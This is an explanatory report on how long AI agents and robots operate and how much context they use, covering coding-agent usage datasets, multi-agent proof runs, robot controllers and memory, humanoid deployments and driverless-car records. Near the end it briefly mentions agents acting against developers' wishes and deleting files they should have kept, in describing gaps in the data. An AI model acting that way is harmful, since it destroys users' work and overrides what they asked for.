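Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. Models are also weak at judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

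If agents work five times as fast as people, a 42-minute turn corresponds to 3.5 hours of human work. OpenAI's agents fail about half of the research tasks in that range, assuming OpenAI also measures task length in human time. In the longest turns, agents are therefore working nearly as long as they can on their own, at least for work like OpenAI's. The median turn corresponds to less than four minutes of human work, which is well within what the agents can do, but many of those turns are probably short because the user wanted something small.

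### Runs that last for days

Companies also announce individual runs that are far longer than anything in these distributions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem completed in 30 hours, about 40 times the 99.9th percentile for a Claude Code turn. Companies choose which runs to announce, usually because they succeeded, so announcements show that such long runs are possible but not how often they happen.

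The 30 hours of work also involved a thousand agents (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). They were repeating an earlier project in which dozens of agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The earlier project ran from 7 to 17 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

| | First run | Second run |
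|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Elapsed time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |
| Human direction | Occasional instructions | None during the run |
| Shared record of the work | Prove2Me, a platform for formal proofs | A database and a code repository |

The second run took about a ninth of the time. If "dozens" means 50 and every agent worked throughout, the second run used about twice as many agent-hours, 28,700 compared with 13,200. The elapsed time fell largely because many more agents worked in parallel. The second team also had a head start of 47 proved lemmas from the first project.

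Neither project could have fit in a single context window. Divided among 50 agents, the first run's output averages about 120 million tokens per agent, more than a hundred times a one-million-token window. In the second run, the average agent wrote about two million tokens, or twice that window. Some of this output was probably reasoning that did not stay in the history, but the counts also exclude everything the agents read.

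The agents could work this way because they kept the state of the project outside their contexts. Anthropic reports that early attempts at the first run failed when agents lost track of what the others had done. Prove2Me solved this with a graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. An agent could look up which statements were ready to prove, work on one and save the result in its own file, without reading the whole history. In the second run, the agents used the database to claim tasks and share notes.

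A large project like this isn't necessarily a long task by METR's definition. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or agents could do them in parallel. The proof falls somewhere between one long task and many short ones, since its roughly 30,000 intermediate theorems build on each other but agents could prove many of them at the same time.

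Parallel work is also common in more ordinary projects. Researchers at OpenAI often run several agent sessions at once, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), so a day of agent work can be spread over many contexts.

Generation speed also weakens the link between how long an agent works and how long its context is. Anthropic offers a fast mode that generates output up to 2.5 times as quickly, which shortens a turn but doesn't reduce its context. Even a 45-second turn may process 500K tokens of context if it comes near the end of a long Claude Code session. An agent that joins on the eleventh day of a project can start with little more than its instructions and one statement to prove.

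## Robots: how much history the control model reads

Robots can work for hours with contexts far shorter than a coding agent's. The model that moves them usually gets input from only the present moment or the last few seconds.

### Controller and planner

In most recent systems, the control model is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a language model trained to output robot movements. It takes camera images, an instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and returns a short series of motor commands. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the approach to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023.

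π0.7, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, is one of the best-documented VLAs. It reads up to six recent frames from each of up to four cameras, the joint positions, and a few lines of text with the task and the current step (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). It can also read up to three generated images of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. Each time it runs, it returns 50 commands. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second and switch to a newer set after 15 or 25, so the model runs only two or three times a second.

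A slower planning model often chooses the steps for the controller to carry out. In the first version of Helix, which the company Figure built for its humanoid robots, the planner ran seven to nine times a second and the controller 200 times, according to VIPS's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*. Figure's *Helix* explains that the two are separate because general vision-language models are too slow to control a body and fast controllers are too narrow. Google's planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, watches video, talks to people and calls a VLA as a tool (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*), much as a coding agent runs commands.

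The controller doesn't need a long history because the current state of the room shows most of what has happened. For example, a plate that the robot has put in the rack will still be there in the next image. Each call therefore starts from fresh images, and the context stays the same length even after eight hours.

π0.7 probably reads around 2K tokens per call, compared with a median of 68K in GitHub Copilot. The model compresses the six frames from each camera into the space of one, so four cameras and three generated images take up the space of seven images. At an assumed 256 tokens per image, that is 1,792 tokens, plus a little text. At two calls a second, the model would still read about 13 million image tokens an hour.

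### How fast video fills a context

A robot that kept every image would quickly fill its context. At 10 images a second and 256 tokens per image, one camera produces 153,600 tokens a minute.

| Cameras | Images per second from each | Tokens per minute | Time to fill a 1M window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15,360 | 65 minutes |
| 1 | 10 | 153,600 | 6.5 minutes |
| 4 | 1 | 61,440 | 16 minutes |
| 4 | 10 | 614,400 | 1.6 minutes |

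256 tokens is a realistic assumption. Google's *Manage sessions for the Live API* gives 258 tokens per second for live video, and Google's *Robotics with streaming* gives a limit of one frame per second for that video. At that rate, each frame takes 258 tokens.

A robot's camera adds tokens to the context even when the robot is standing still, while a coding agent's context grows only when the agent or the user acts. At one image a second, a single camera adds 1.7K tokens in about seven seconds, as much as an average coding call adds.

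Time is an even tighter limit than the context window. In *MEM*, another paper from Physical Intelligence, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) put the limit at a few hundred milliseconds per response. When they passed each past frame to the model separately, it became too slow after a few frames, even on a data-centre chip. Some controllers have even less time. Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* reports 39.9 milliseconds per call, or about 25 calls a second, for NVIDIA's humanoid VLA on a computer small enough to fit inside a robot.

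### Ways of keeping memory

A robot's current camera view does not show some facts, such as what is in a closed drawer or whether the robot has already put soap on a dish. MEM keeps a memory of them as compressed video for the controller and a text summary for the planner.

The video part changes how the model processes images. The model divides each image into patches and normally compares every patch with every other patch in the same image. Comparing all patches across six frames of 256 patches each would take (6 × 256)², or about 2.4 million, comparisons per layer. MEM instead compares patches within each frame and, in every fourth layer, also compares each patch with the patch in the same position in earlier frames. This takes about 400,000 comparisons per layer. The model then drops the older frames and passes on only the current frame's tokens, which carry information about the earlier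 frames.

The planner keeps its summary in ordinary language and rewrites it throughout the task. After the robot puts away three bowls of different colours, for example, the planner might record only that three bowls are in the top right cabinet. This resembles compaction in a coding agent, except that compaction happens when the window is nearly full.

A third method is to keep a few key frames. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate vision-language model to check the camera once a second for events that matter to the task, such as a drawer opening. The controller receives the current images and the frames from those events. Each check takes three to five seconds, so the newest event may be missing when the controller needs it.

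Figure gave its package-sorting robot a visual memory of a few seconds, according to Xataka On's *After Working Alone for an Hour, the Figure 02 Robot Can Retain*. This lets the robot remember that it has already turned a package to a certain angle. Google DeepMind's (2026) model card for one of its VLAs lists the inputs as text, images and joint positions, but doesn't give a number of past images. NVIDIA describes the inputs of GR00T N1.7 in similar terms.

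None of the figures in this table was measured on robots in everyday use.

| System | Form of memory | How far back it reaches | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7, controller | Six compressed frames per camera | About 5 seconds | Design limit |
| MEM, controller | 6 to 18 compressed frames per camera | 5 to 54 seconds | Design setting in experiments |
| MEM, planner | Text summary | Up to 15 minutes | Length of the test tasks |
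| BPP, controller | Key frames | The whole attempt, up to about 90 seconds | Length of the test tasks |
| Figure 02, controller | Recent images | A few seconds | Press description |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2, planner | Live video in the context | About 8.5 minutes | Calculated from a 131,072-token limit |

The lack of usage data matters less for controllers than for coding agents, because a controller's context length hardly changes once its history is full. A controller that reads six frames at one-second intervals reaches that point a few seconds after it starts. A coding agent with a one-million-token window, by contrast, may use a tenth of it or all of it. A planner's context limit likewise does not show how much of the window it normally uses.

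### Does more history help?

Mark and colleagues tested how history affects a two-armed robot's success on four tasks that require memory. For each task, they trained four versions of a controller with the same architecture on human demonstrations and varied the history. The first version received only the current images. The second also received past images at regular intervals. The third received the same images as the second and was also trained to predict its own past movements. The fourth used key frames. The table shows how often each version succeeded.

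| Task | Current images | Regular history | History plus prediction | Key frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Put two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Swap a mug in a coffee machine | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Unstack and restack a puzzle | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |
| Average | 14.4% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 53.6% |

Regular history did worse than no history on two tasks and better on the other two. The number of attempts was probably small. The drawer results are all multiples of one ninth, so they may come from as few as nine attempts, in which case 11.1% and 0% differ by a single success. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that history hurts performance, but much stronger evidence that the choice of frames matters, since key frames did better than regular history on every task and four times as well on average.

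The failures help explain why. With regular history, the robot sometimes went through the motion of dropping marshmallows when its gripper was empty, as if it were replaying a demonstration. Researchers call one form of this the copycat problem, in which a controller learns to repeat its previous action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) also gives an example from driving, in which a model given the car's speed can learn that a stopped car stays stopped, because that is nearly always true from one moment to the next in the training data.

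Mark and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the demonstrations. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with length, and skilled human operators demonstrate only a small fraction of them. A robot that misses the spoon three times has a history that no demonstration contained. In a simulated task where the robot enters a seven-digit code, the researchers also trained the model to report how many buttons it had pressed. Its reports became more accurate on new human demonstrations, but on its own attempts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and its success rate at the task fell from 56% to 19%.

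More data can solve the problem, at least for some tasks. With enough demonstrations of the mug task, regular history worked as well as key frames. Torne and colleagues trained a model with memory on a large and varied collection of robot data and other video. It did as well as their model without memory on difficult tasks that need no memory, and better on tasks that need it. When a person hid an object in one of four drawers, the model without memory opened the right one 25% of the time, as expected by chance. Adding memory only in the last stage of training worked noticeably less well.

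Text memory can fail in the same way. Torne and colleagues tried giving the planner a list of all its earlier instructions instead of a summary, and performance was significantly worse. In the demonstrations, "pick up bowl" usually appeared once. When the robot kept failing, the list could contain that instruction three times in a row, which the planner had rarely seen in training. The summary avoided this problem because it changed only after the robot had picked up the bowl.

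The developers were testing their own methods, and Torne and colleagues made only 10 attempts per model and task. But both papers suggest that a longer history helps only if the training data contain similar histories. *Workspace Models* (2026) also finds that performance falls as tasks require a longer memory.

### Session limits for live video

Google's planner runs on the Live API, a service that also lets developers build assistants that watch and listen continuously. By default, audio-only sessions last up to about 15 minutes, and sessions with audio and video last up to about two minutes. Google attributes both limits to a context window of 128K tokens.

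A 128K-token window doesn't explain the two-minute limit. Video and sound together use 283 tokens a second, so they would take between seven and eight minutes to fill it. Two minutes would use about 34K tokens. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* lists a default window of 32K tokens for one live model, which can be raised to 128K, so the two-minute limit was probably calculated for the smaller window.

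A little evidence comes from actual use. In *Gemini Live API*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer reports audio-only sessions of 27 and 51 minutes. At 25 tokens a second, 51 minutes of audio is about 77K tokens, which would fit in a 128K window but not a 32K one. However, the times come from the logs of a separate calling service, which may have kept the call open after the model's session ended.

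These limits apply to uncompressed sessions. Google's *Start and manage live sessions* says that compressing the context allows a session to continue indefinitely. Connections last about 10 minutes, according to Google's *limits and specs*, but a program can reconnect and resume the same session. An assistant could therefore watch a room all day with only the last few minutes of video in its context.

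Video alone does not prompt a robot's planner to act, so the developer's program has to send heartbeats like OpenClaw's, each with a recent image. The sample code in Google's *支持流式传输的机器人*, the Chinese version of the streaming guide, sends one every second. Each heartbeat counts as a user message, so at that rate a robot would go through 3,600 turns an hour by the definition used for coding agents, nearly all of them with nothing to report.

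The text of that heartbeat is about 70 tokens. If every image and heartbeat stayed in the context, they would fill the planner's window in under seven minutes, even without the model's replies. Google promotes the model for tasks of about that length. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes them as lasting several minutes and involving hundreds of decisions.

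## Robots and driverless cars: how long tasks and operation last

Working longer increases a robot's context length only if the robot keeps a growing record, as a planner that watches live video does. Published durations cover either a single episode, an uninterrupted run that ends when the robot has to stop or a person steps in, or a working shift, which may contain many runs by several robots.

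In May 2026, Figure livestreamed its humanoid robots sorting packages on a conveyor belt. According to heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*, they handled 249,560 packages in 200 hours, so each task took an average of 2.9 seconds. Each robot could work for about four hours before its battery ran low and another robot took over.

Google's planner uses 258 tokens per second of live video. At that rate, a planner that kept every token would accumulate about 750 per package, 3.7 million per battery charge and 186 million over the whole livestream.

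### Episodes in robot datasets

Most public data on episode length comes from demonstrations, in which a person steers a robot through a task to record training data for a model. The demonstrations in *On Bringing Robots Home* (2023) covered tasks as simple as turning on a light switch and had a mean length of 3.82 seconds and a median of 3.49.

Later collections contain longer tasks. *DROID* (2024) has recordings from 52 buildings, and *RoboAtom* (2026) combines 16 sources, some simulated. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) covers laundry and other chores, and *PAIR* (2026) covers a household robot that operates appliances. *RoboHarness* (2026) gives totals for two more collections, AgiBot World and RoboMIND.

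The longest episodes come from BEHAVIOR, a competition in which robots do household tasks in a simulator. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) gives its size, and *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the distribution of its episode lengths. For most of the other collections, the mean episode length has to be computed by dividing total hours by the number of episodes.

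| Collection | Episodes | Hours | Mean length | Origin of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMIND | 107,000 | 305.5 | 10.3 seconds | Computed |
| AgiBot World | 1,001,552 | 2,976.4 | 10.7 seconds | Computed |
| *DROID* | 76,000 | 350 | 16.6 seconds | Computed |
| *RoboAtom* | 1,446,974 | 16,882.1 | 42 seconds | Computed |
| *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation* | 32,518 | 531.7 | 59 seconds | Computed |
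| *PAIR*, full tasks | 120 | 4.35 | 130.5 seconds | Published |
| BEHAVIOR 2026 | 20,000 | About 1,950 | 351.5 seconds | Published |

A mean can hide a lot of variation. *PAIR* also has 220 demonstrations of single skills, which average 21.9 seconds. The mean over all 340 recordings is 60 seconds, which is typical of neither the skills nor the full tasks. Recordings in *RoboAtom* range from a few seconds to several minutes.

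The mean also depends on where researchers cut the recordings. *Robometer* (2026) counts each skill within 34,098 AgiBot recordings as an additional recording, which brings the total to 216,911. If the skills cover the full recordings, this lowers the mean length by about two thirds.

BEHAVIOR demonstrations have a median length of 5.58 minutes and a mean of 5.86, but some are much longer. At Google's rate for live video, a demonstration of average length would take up about 91K tokens, which would fit in the planner's window. The tasks have not become longer over time. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) reports that the 50 tasks in the 2025 edition averaged 6.6 minutes, and the longest task averaged 14 minutes. The 2026 edition kept those tasks and added 50 more, which must average about 5.1 minutes to bring the overall mean down to 5.86.

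### Why demonstrations are a poor guide to use

Researchers usually keep only successful demonstrations, because they use them to teach a model how to do a task. The 340 recordings in *PAIR* contain 5.7 hours of work, but collecting them took one operator about 100 hours, including failed and repeated attempts. But when a robot at work drops a cup and tries again, both attempts take time, and both stay in its history if it keeps one.

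For *MolmoAct2* (2026), researchers filtered *DROID* to keep only successful episodes and removed the stretches in which the robot was idle. That makes sense for training, but the filtered data leaves out the waiting that may take up much of a working robot's day.

The lengths also depend on the human operator's speed, and a model controlling the same robot may be slower or faster. BEHAVIOR's organisers stop a robot's attempt once it has taken 1.5 times as long as the average human demonstration, so the attempt times don't measure how long the robots would have run without that limit.

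A working robot, unlike one in a demonstration, also goes on to another task when it finishes one. In November 2026, the Chinese company AgiBot livestreamed six robots working in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reports that they completed 1,730 tasks. That is an average of one task per robot every five minutes, and 683 of the tasks were greetings, which presumably took seconds. A planner that kept live video would have filled much of its context with footage of the robot waiting.

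### What counts as an uninterrupted run

The length of a run depends on what counts as an interruption. *Habilis-β* (2026) defines this unusually clearly. The robot repeats a task for a fixed period, typically an hour, and the paper counts an intervention when the robot exceeds the time limit for one cycle or an operator stops it. The run continues after a reset.

An hour of operation is too short to show that a robot rarely needs help. If interventions happen at random and average one every 20 minutes, the robot still has a 5% chance (e⁻³) of getting through an hour without any. By the same reasoning, 200 hours without an intervention would be good evidence that they happen less often than once every 67 hours.

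Figure's livestream does not quite provide that evidence. The company's chief executive reported no failures over the 200 hours, but heise notes that the robots sometimes dropped packages or placed them incorrectly. These mistakes evidently did not count as failures, and it is unclear whether every case in which a person helped would have counted.

The number of hours per robot is also unclear. The heise article mentions three robots, Bob, Jim and Rose. Jungco (2026), in *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, names Bob, Frank, Gary and Rose at an earlier point in the same livestream. If these five robots worked equally long, each worked 40 hours in total. Jungco notes that the results come from Figure's own broadcast, not an independent audit.

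Reports of Xiaomi's eight-hour factory shift have similar gaps. Xiaomi said its robots sorted parts without human intervention, but it did not give the number of parts or the success rate (Maxam, 2026, *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*). A blog post that Maxam cites puts the charging stops at 3 hours 2 minutes and 6 hours 3 minutes into the shift. If that is right, the longest uninterrupted run was about three hours.

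There is even less evidence from homes. Xiaomi also tested its model in staff apartments for 30 minutes, and it reportedly completed more than 50 chains of tasks. If one robot did them in sequence, each chain averaged less than 36 seconds.

### Demonstrations and sustained deployment

A livestream can show that a robot can work for a long time, but only a sustained deployment shows how long it works when a customer depends on it. The robots' makers supplied the times for both.

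| Operation | Kind | Reported time | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, car factory | Demonstration | 8 hours | None, according to Xiaomi |
| AgiBot, convenience store | Demonstration | 24 hours, six robots | Not reported |
| Figure, package sorting | Demonstration | 200 hours, several robots in rotation | "No failures", according to Figure |
| Figure, BMW plant | Deployment | Over 1,250 hours in 11 months | Goal of zero per shift, result not published |
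| Agility Robotics, customer sites | Deployment | Over 65,000 hours | Not published |

At BMW's plant in South Carolina, Figure's robots loaded sheet-metal parts for welding. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. It defines an intervention as a person pausing or resetting the robot, but gives only a goal for interventions and not the actual count, so readers can't tell how long the robots ran without one.

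The total of 1,250 hours equals 125 full shifts, or about six months of weekdays, roughly half of what 11 months of such shifts would give. The difference may be because the robot only practised outside production hours until some time in March 2025, according to a BMW spokesperson cited by Fortune (2025). The spokesperson also said that only one robot worked at any given time, although Figure's chief executive had written of a "fleet". Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that the whole pilot used two robots.

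Figure's numbers also allow a rough estimate of how much of this time the robots spent loading. They loaded over 90,000 parts, three per cycle, which makes about 30,000 cycles. At the required 84 seconds per cycle, that would take 700 hours. The other 550 hours could have gone to waiting, practice or cycles that took too long. The total runtime does not show how long the robot had been working continuously at any given moment.

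Agility's humanoid Digit, which moves containers in warehouses and factories, has logged far more time. The company reports more than 65,000 operating hours across nine customer sites, according to Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*. One robot working 2,000 hours a year would take about 32 years to reach that total, but we can't work out the length of a typical shift without knowing how many robots shared the hours.

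The best-known site is a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. Agility Robotics reports that its Digit robots have moved over 100,000 containers there (*Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment*), but neither company has published how many hours or robots this took (Nexithon Technologies, *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger*, 2026). Nexithon found no public figures from anyone for hours per robot, uptime or the share of tasks that need a person. Counts of robots can also conflict. The manufacturer Schaeffler has spoken of three Digits in its US plants, while Agility's slides show eight.

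Shifts may get longer, as Agility's target for its next Digit is more than 20 hours of work a day (Ticong, 2026, *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*). Most humanoids were still in labs and showrooms in October 2026 (Sellers, 2026, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*), so there may be few long deployments to report on.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have far better records. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, that is about 13.6 million hours, or roughly 200 times Agility's total.

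Outsiders can check the number of Waymo's crashes more easily than the distance its cars drive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal regulator, requires operators of driverless cars to report crashes, including minor ones, and can investigate if it suspects inconsistencies. Waymo publishes the identifiers of its crash reports, so researchers can match its analysis to NHTSA's data. But Waymo counts the miles itself and publishes them voluntarily on its safety page.

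Waymo does not give a typical trip length on that page, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles through March 2026, so it added 50.7 million in the next three months. According to Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025), it reached a million rides a month in spring 2025 and expected a million a week by the end of 2026. If the rate in those three months was between those two rates, Waymo gave 3 to 13 million rides, or one for every 4 to 17 miles driven. At 20 miles an hour, that is roughly 10 to 50 minutes per ride. The average is probably lower, because the miles should include driving without passengers.

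These records show how much the cars drove and how often they were in crashes, but do not show what the driving model held in memory. A trip would produce the same entries whether the model read only the last second of sensor data or the last ten minutes. The mileage also does not show whether anything from one ride remains in the model's context during the next.

### The missing fleet data

No public source seems to give context lengths measured across a fleet of working robots. The deployment reports list hours, parts and containers instead. Multiplying a fleet's hours by a video token rate would not give these lengths, because most robots do not keep every image.

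A company could provide the missing data without releasing any images, much as *TraceLab* keeps token counts and deletes the text. The log would need these fields:

| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Robot, run and task identifiers | To group calls and find the peak context of each run |
| Model, version and role | To separate controllers from planners |
| Time and input tokens of each call, including cached ones | To calculate the distribution of context lengths |
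| Age of the oldest image or text in the context, and of the oldest event in any summary | To show how far back the memory reaches, since compressed frames take up few tokens |
| Context limit | To show when the limit cuts off the distribution |
| Each reduction in context, with its cause | To distinguish a summary from a restart, a battery change or a new task |
| Each intervention, with its type, and the result of each task | To measure time between interventions and compare it with context length |

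A controller that runs twice a second makes 57,600 calls in an eight-hour shift, nearly all with the same context length. A controller's log would only need to record the length at the start and whenever it changes, and the number of calls in between. Planners make fewer calls, so each call can have its own entry.

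## Why the figures differ and what the public data leave out

For software agents, unlike robots, there are enough measurements to compare. The table lists the main datasets from real use. A blank cell means the source gives no figure, and "session peaks" means each session counts once, at its longest context.

| Source | Period | Users | Calls / sessions | Median context | 90th / 99th percentile | Figures describe | Median session | Data |
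|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, GitHub Copilot | 1 week, June 2026 | 3.2 million, US | 760.5M / 13.5M | 68K | | Calls | 4.2 minutes | Release planned |
| Zhu and colleagues, Claude Code | Oct 2025–June 2026 | 37 developers | 140,338 / 2,676 | 126K, cached only | 467K / 918K, cached only | Calls | 5.1 minutes, both agents | Released without text |
| Zhu and colleagues, Codex | Sept 2025–June 2026 | 22 developers | 216,823 / 1,589 | 116K, cached only | 202K / 231K, cached only | Calls | 5.1 minutes, both agents | Released without text |
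| Quilici and colleagues, Claude Code | 2026 | SemiAnalysis staff | – / 393 | 142K | | Calls | | Released, hashed |
| Min and colleagues, Claude Code | 6 weeks | | – / 75,076 | 62K (mean) | | Final turns | | |
| Min and colleagues, OpenClaw | 6 weeks | | – / 177,481 | 43K (mean) | | Final turns | | |
| Zheng and colleagues, Ant Group | 2 weeks | | 11.7M / 948,400 | 70K | 229K / – | Calls | | Release planned |
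| Arya and colleagues, Deep Research | 8 days, June 2026 | | 17.0M / 691,293 | 84K | 194K / 267K | Session peaks | | Generator planned |
| Arya and colleagues, Enterprise Chat | 24 hours, July 2026 | | 104.0M / 13.2M | About 34K | | Session peaks | | Withheld |
| Gretz and colleagues, IBM | Published Nov 2026 | | | 50K–100K | | Calls | | Summary only |
| Aubakirova and colleagues, OpenRouter | Late 2025 | All uses | | Over 6K (mean) | | Calls | | Summary only |
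| Richards and colleagues, Copilot cloud agent | May 2025–Sept 2026 | 40,565 public projects | – / 363,624 | | | | | Released with text |

The 2026 medians range from about 34K to 142K tokens, a factor of four. Some of that spread comes from real differences between products and users, and some from how researchers selected and counted the calls.

### Causes of disagreement

Context window size mostly affects the longest contexts, as the comparison of Claude Code and Codex showed. It probably explains less of the gap between the Copilot and Claude Code medians, because 63% of Copilot calls came from sessions that never compacted.

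Context length may depend as much on users and their work as on the product. Zhu and colleagues studied researchers using Claude Code and found a mean context of about 203K tokens per call. Min and colleagues found a mean of 62K at the final turn of Claude Code sessions that ran mostly on ByteDance's models. Part of this threefold gap comes from weighting, since the first figure is an average over calls and the second is an average over final turns. The models may also have had different context windows.

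The figures also depend on which users and calls are included. Gretz and colleagues compared IBM's agent traffic with a public trace from SemiAnalysis. The median call had 50K–100K tokens at IBM and 100K–200K in the public trace, where about a third of calls exceeded 200K. SemiAnalysis excluded sessions with fewer than 20 calls, but this removed few calls, so the difference probably has more to do with who the users were. Arya and colleagues had to leave about 28% of Enterprise Chat calls out of their session figures because those calls had no valid session identifier.

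Deep Research's 84K and Copilot's 68K aren't directly comparable because one is a median of session peaks and the other is a median of calls. They therefore don't show that research agents have longer contexts than coding agents.

Which tokens count as new also varies by provider and model version. A model's reply becomes part of the next call's context. Zhu and colleagues found that the next call usually read the reply from the cache with GPT-5.4, but usually processed it again as new input with GPT-5.5 and Claude. The median reply has 214 tokens and the median call has 875 new tokens, so switching model versions could change the count of new tokens by roughly a quarter without changing the context length.

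Subagents can change the median even more. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the lifecycle*, studied two production coding agents at a large cloud provider. In one, subagents made between 1.6% and 86.5% of the model calls, depending on the turn. Suppose the main agent's calls have 100K tokens each and the subagents' calls have 20K. The median call then has 100K tokens when subagents make 1.6% of the calls and 20K when they make 86.5%, although the main conversation is equally long in both cases.

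Collection dates explain little of the spread among the 2026 figures. If contexts doubled every 11 months, as average prompts on OpenRouter may have done, two datasets collected five months apart would differ by a factor of less than 1.4. The OpenRouter average is older than the other figures, but it is low mainly because most of the calls probably did not come from agents.

### Patterns that recur

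In the data from Copilot, Ant Group, IBM and TraceLab, the typical call reads between 100 and 600 times as many tokens as it writes. Some studies leave reasoning tokens out of their output counts, but that doesn't fully explain the gap, because TraceLab's counts include them.

The ratio is lower in Deep Research, at 52 to 1 over all calls. It is a poor way to recognise an agent, because context makes up a larger share of all tokens in Enterprise Chat, the simpler product (99%), than in Deep Research (98%). The agents differ in having longer inputs.

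The agent, not the user, triggers 87% of calls in Copilot and 89% in both TraceLab and Deep Research, but only 60% in Enterprise Chat.

These are shares of calls, and a typical turn can look quite different. The median TraceLab turn has one call triggered by the user and one triggered by a tool result, and a fifth of Copilot turns consist of a single call. A minority of long turns accounts for most of the calls that agents start. Averages also obscure how short a typical turn can be. In *SWE-chat*, each developer prompt led to about nine tool uses on average, which is close to TraceLab's average of 10.8, but TraceLab's median is two.

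Typical sessions are short in several of the datasets. The median session lasts four to five minutes in Copilot and TraceLab, and has two calls at Ant Group and one in Microsoft's Enterprise Assistant. Deep Research is an exception among the office products, with a median of 13 calls. SemiAnalysis' staff may be another exception, since they averaged about 410 calls per session, five times the TraceLab average.

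In both Copilot and Ant Group's platform, fewer than a tenth of sessions account for roughly half of the load. Load is also concentrated among users. The median Copilot user consumed 3.2 million input tokens in the week, while the user at the 90th percentile consumed 38 million.

Automated work seems to contribute less to this concentration. At Ant Group, sessions with only user-started tasks make 61.0% of all calls but 80.1% of the calls in the busiest 5% of sessions. Enterprise Chat sessions are fairly small, but they still put pressure on Microsoft's servers because hundreds of thousands can be open at once.

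Coding workloads reuse cached text more heavily than the other workloads measured. The cache supplied 95.7% of input tokens in TraceLab and 94.1% in *TokTier*, compared with 80% in Deep Research, 51% in Enterprise Assistant and 27% in Enterprise Chat.

The share of input that comes from the cache also depends on the servers. When Fu and colleagues replayed coding sessions on a cluster with a common caching program, the cache supplied only 28% of the input on average, although it could have supplied 83%. A low share therefore doesn't prove that an agent's contexts have little in common.

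### What the data leave out

The most serious gap is that almost no data from real use connect context length with success or harm. Copilot's telemetry does not record whether the agent solved the problem. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) takes its context lengths from a production platform but its success rates at different window sizes from public test sets.

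The best evidence comes from controlled experiments. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* covers nine models, four kinds of task and five task lengths. The success rate fell geometrically with the number of steps. If each step succeeds with probability *r*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *rⁿ*, so an agent that is 99% reliable per step completes 100 steps only 37% of the time. Limiting the context made the decline steeper, which suggests that long contexts were not its main cause. The study projects a 24% success rate for 100-step production tasks.

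Records from real use would be harder to interpret, because difficult tasks lead to both long contexts and failures. Liu and colleagues cite a benchmark study in which failed attempts were longer than successful ones, but this alone does not show that length caused the failures. Researchers would have to compare tasks of similar difficulty whose contexts reached different lengths.

Researchers could use *SWE-chat* and *AgentLogs* to compare context length with whether users got what they wanted, since both contain the text of sessions and their token counts. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* examines 20,574 sessions for conflicts between what developers wanted and what their agents did, but about 72% of those sessions come from chat histories without token counts. No public dataset seems to link context length to harm, such as an agent deleting files it should have kept.

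The next most serious gap is the lack of data on non-coding agents. Deep Research is the only clearly non-coding agent in the table with published upper percentiles. There are almost no public token counts from real use for search, customer-service or browser agents, or for robots. Applying the coding figures to these systems would be a guess.

Jobs that spread over several contexts are also hard to identify in public data. Chen, Waddington and colleagues (2026), in *The Storage View of KV Cache*, compared 15 workloads from 11 collections of traces. They found no public trace with the model inputs needed to reconstruct how one session branches into several growing contexts, so they recorded their own trace of a research agent on 50 test tasks. The agent made an average of 39.5 calls per task but divided them among many short contexts, so at most 20% of the input could have come from the cache.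 Without labels connecting these contexts, an analyst might mistake one large job for many small ones.

An agent can also save its notes in a file for a later session to read. A log without text shows this as an ordinary file read. The later session may start with a short context even though it continues a week of work. Sohail and colleagues avoid part of the problem for Copilot's cloud agent by grouping the sessions that belong to the same proposed set of code changes.

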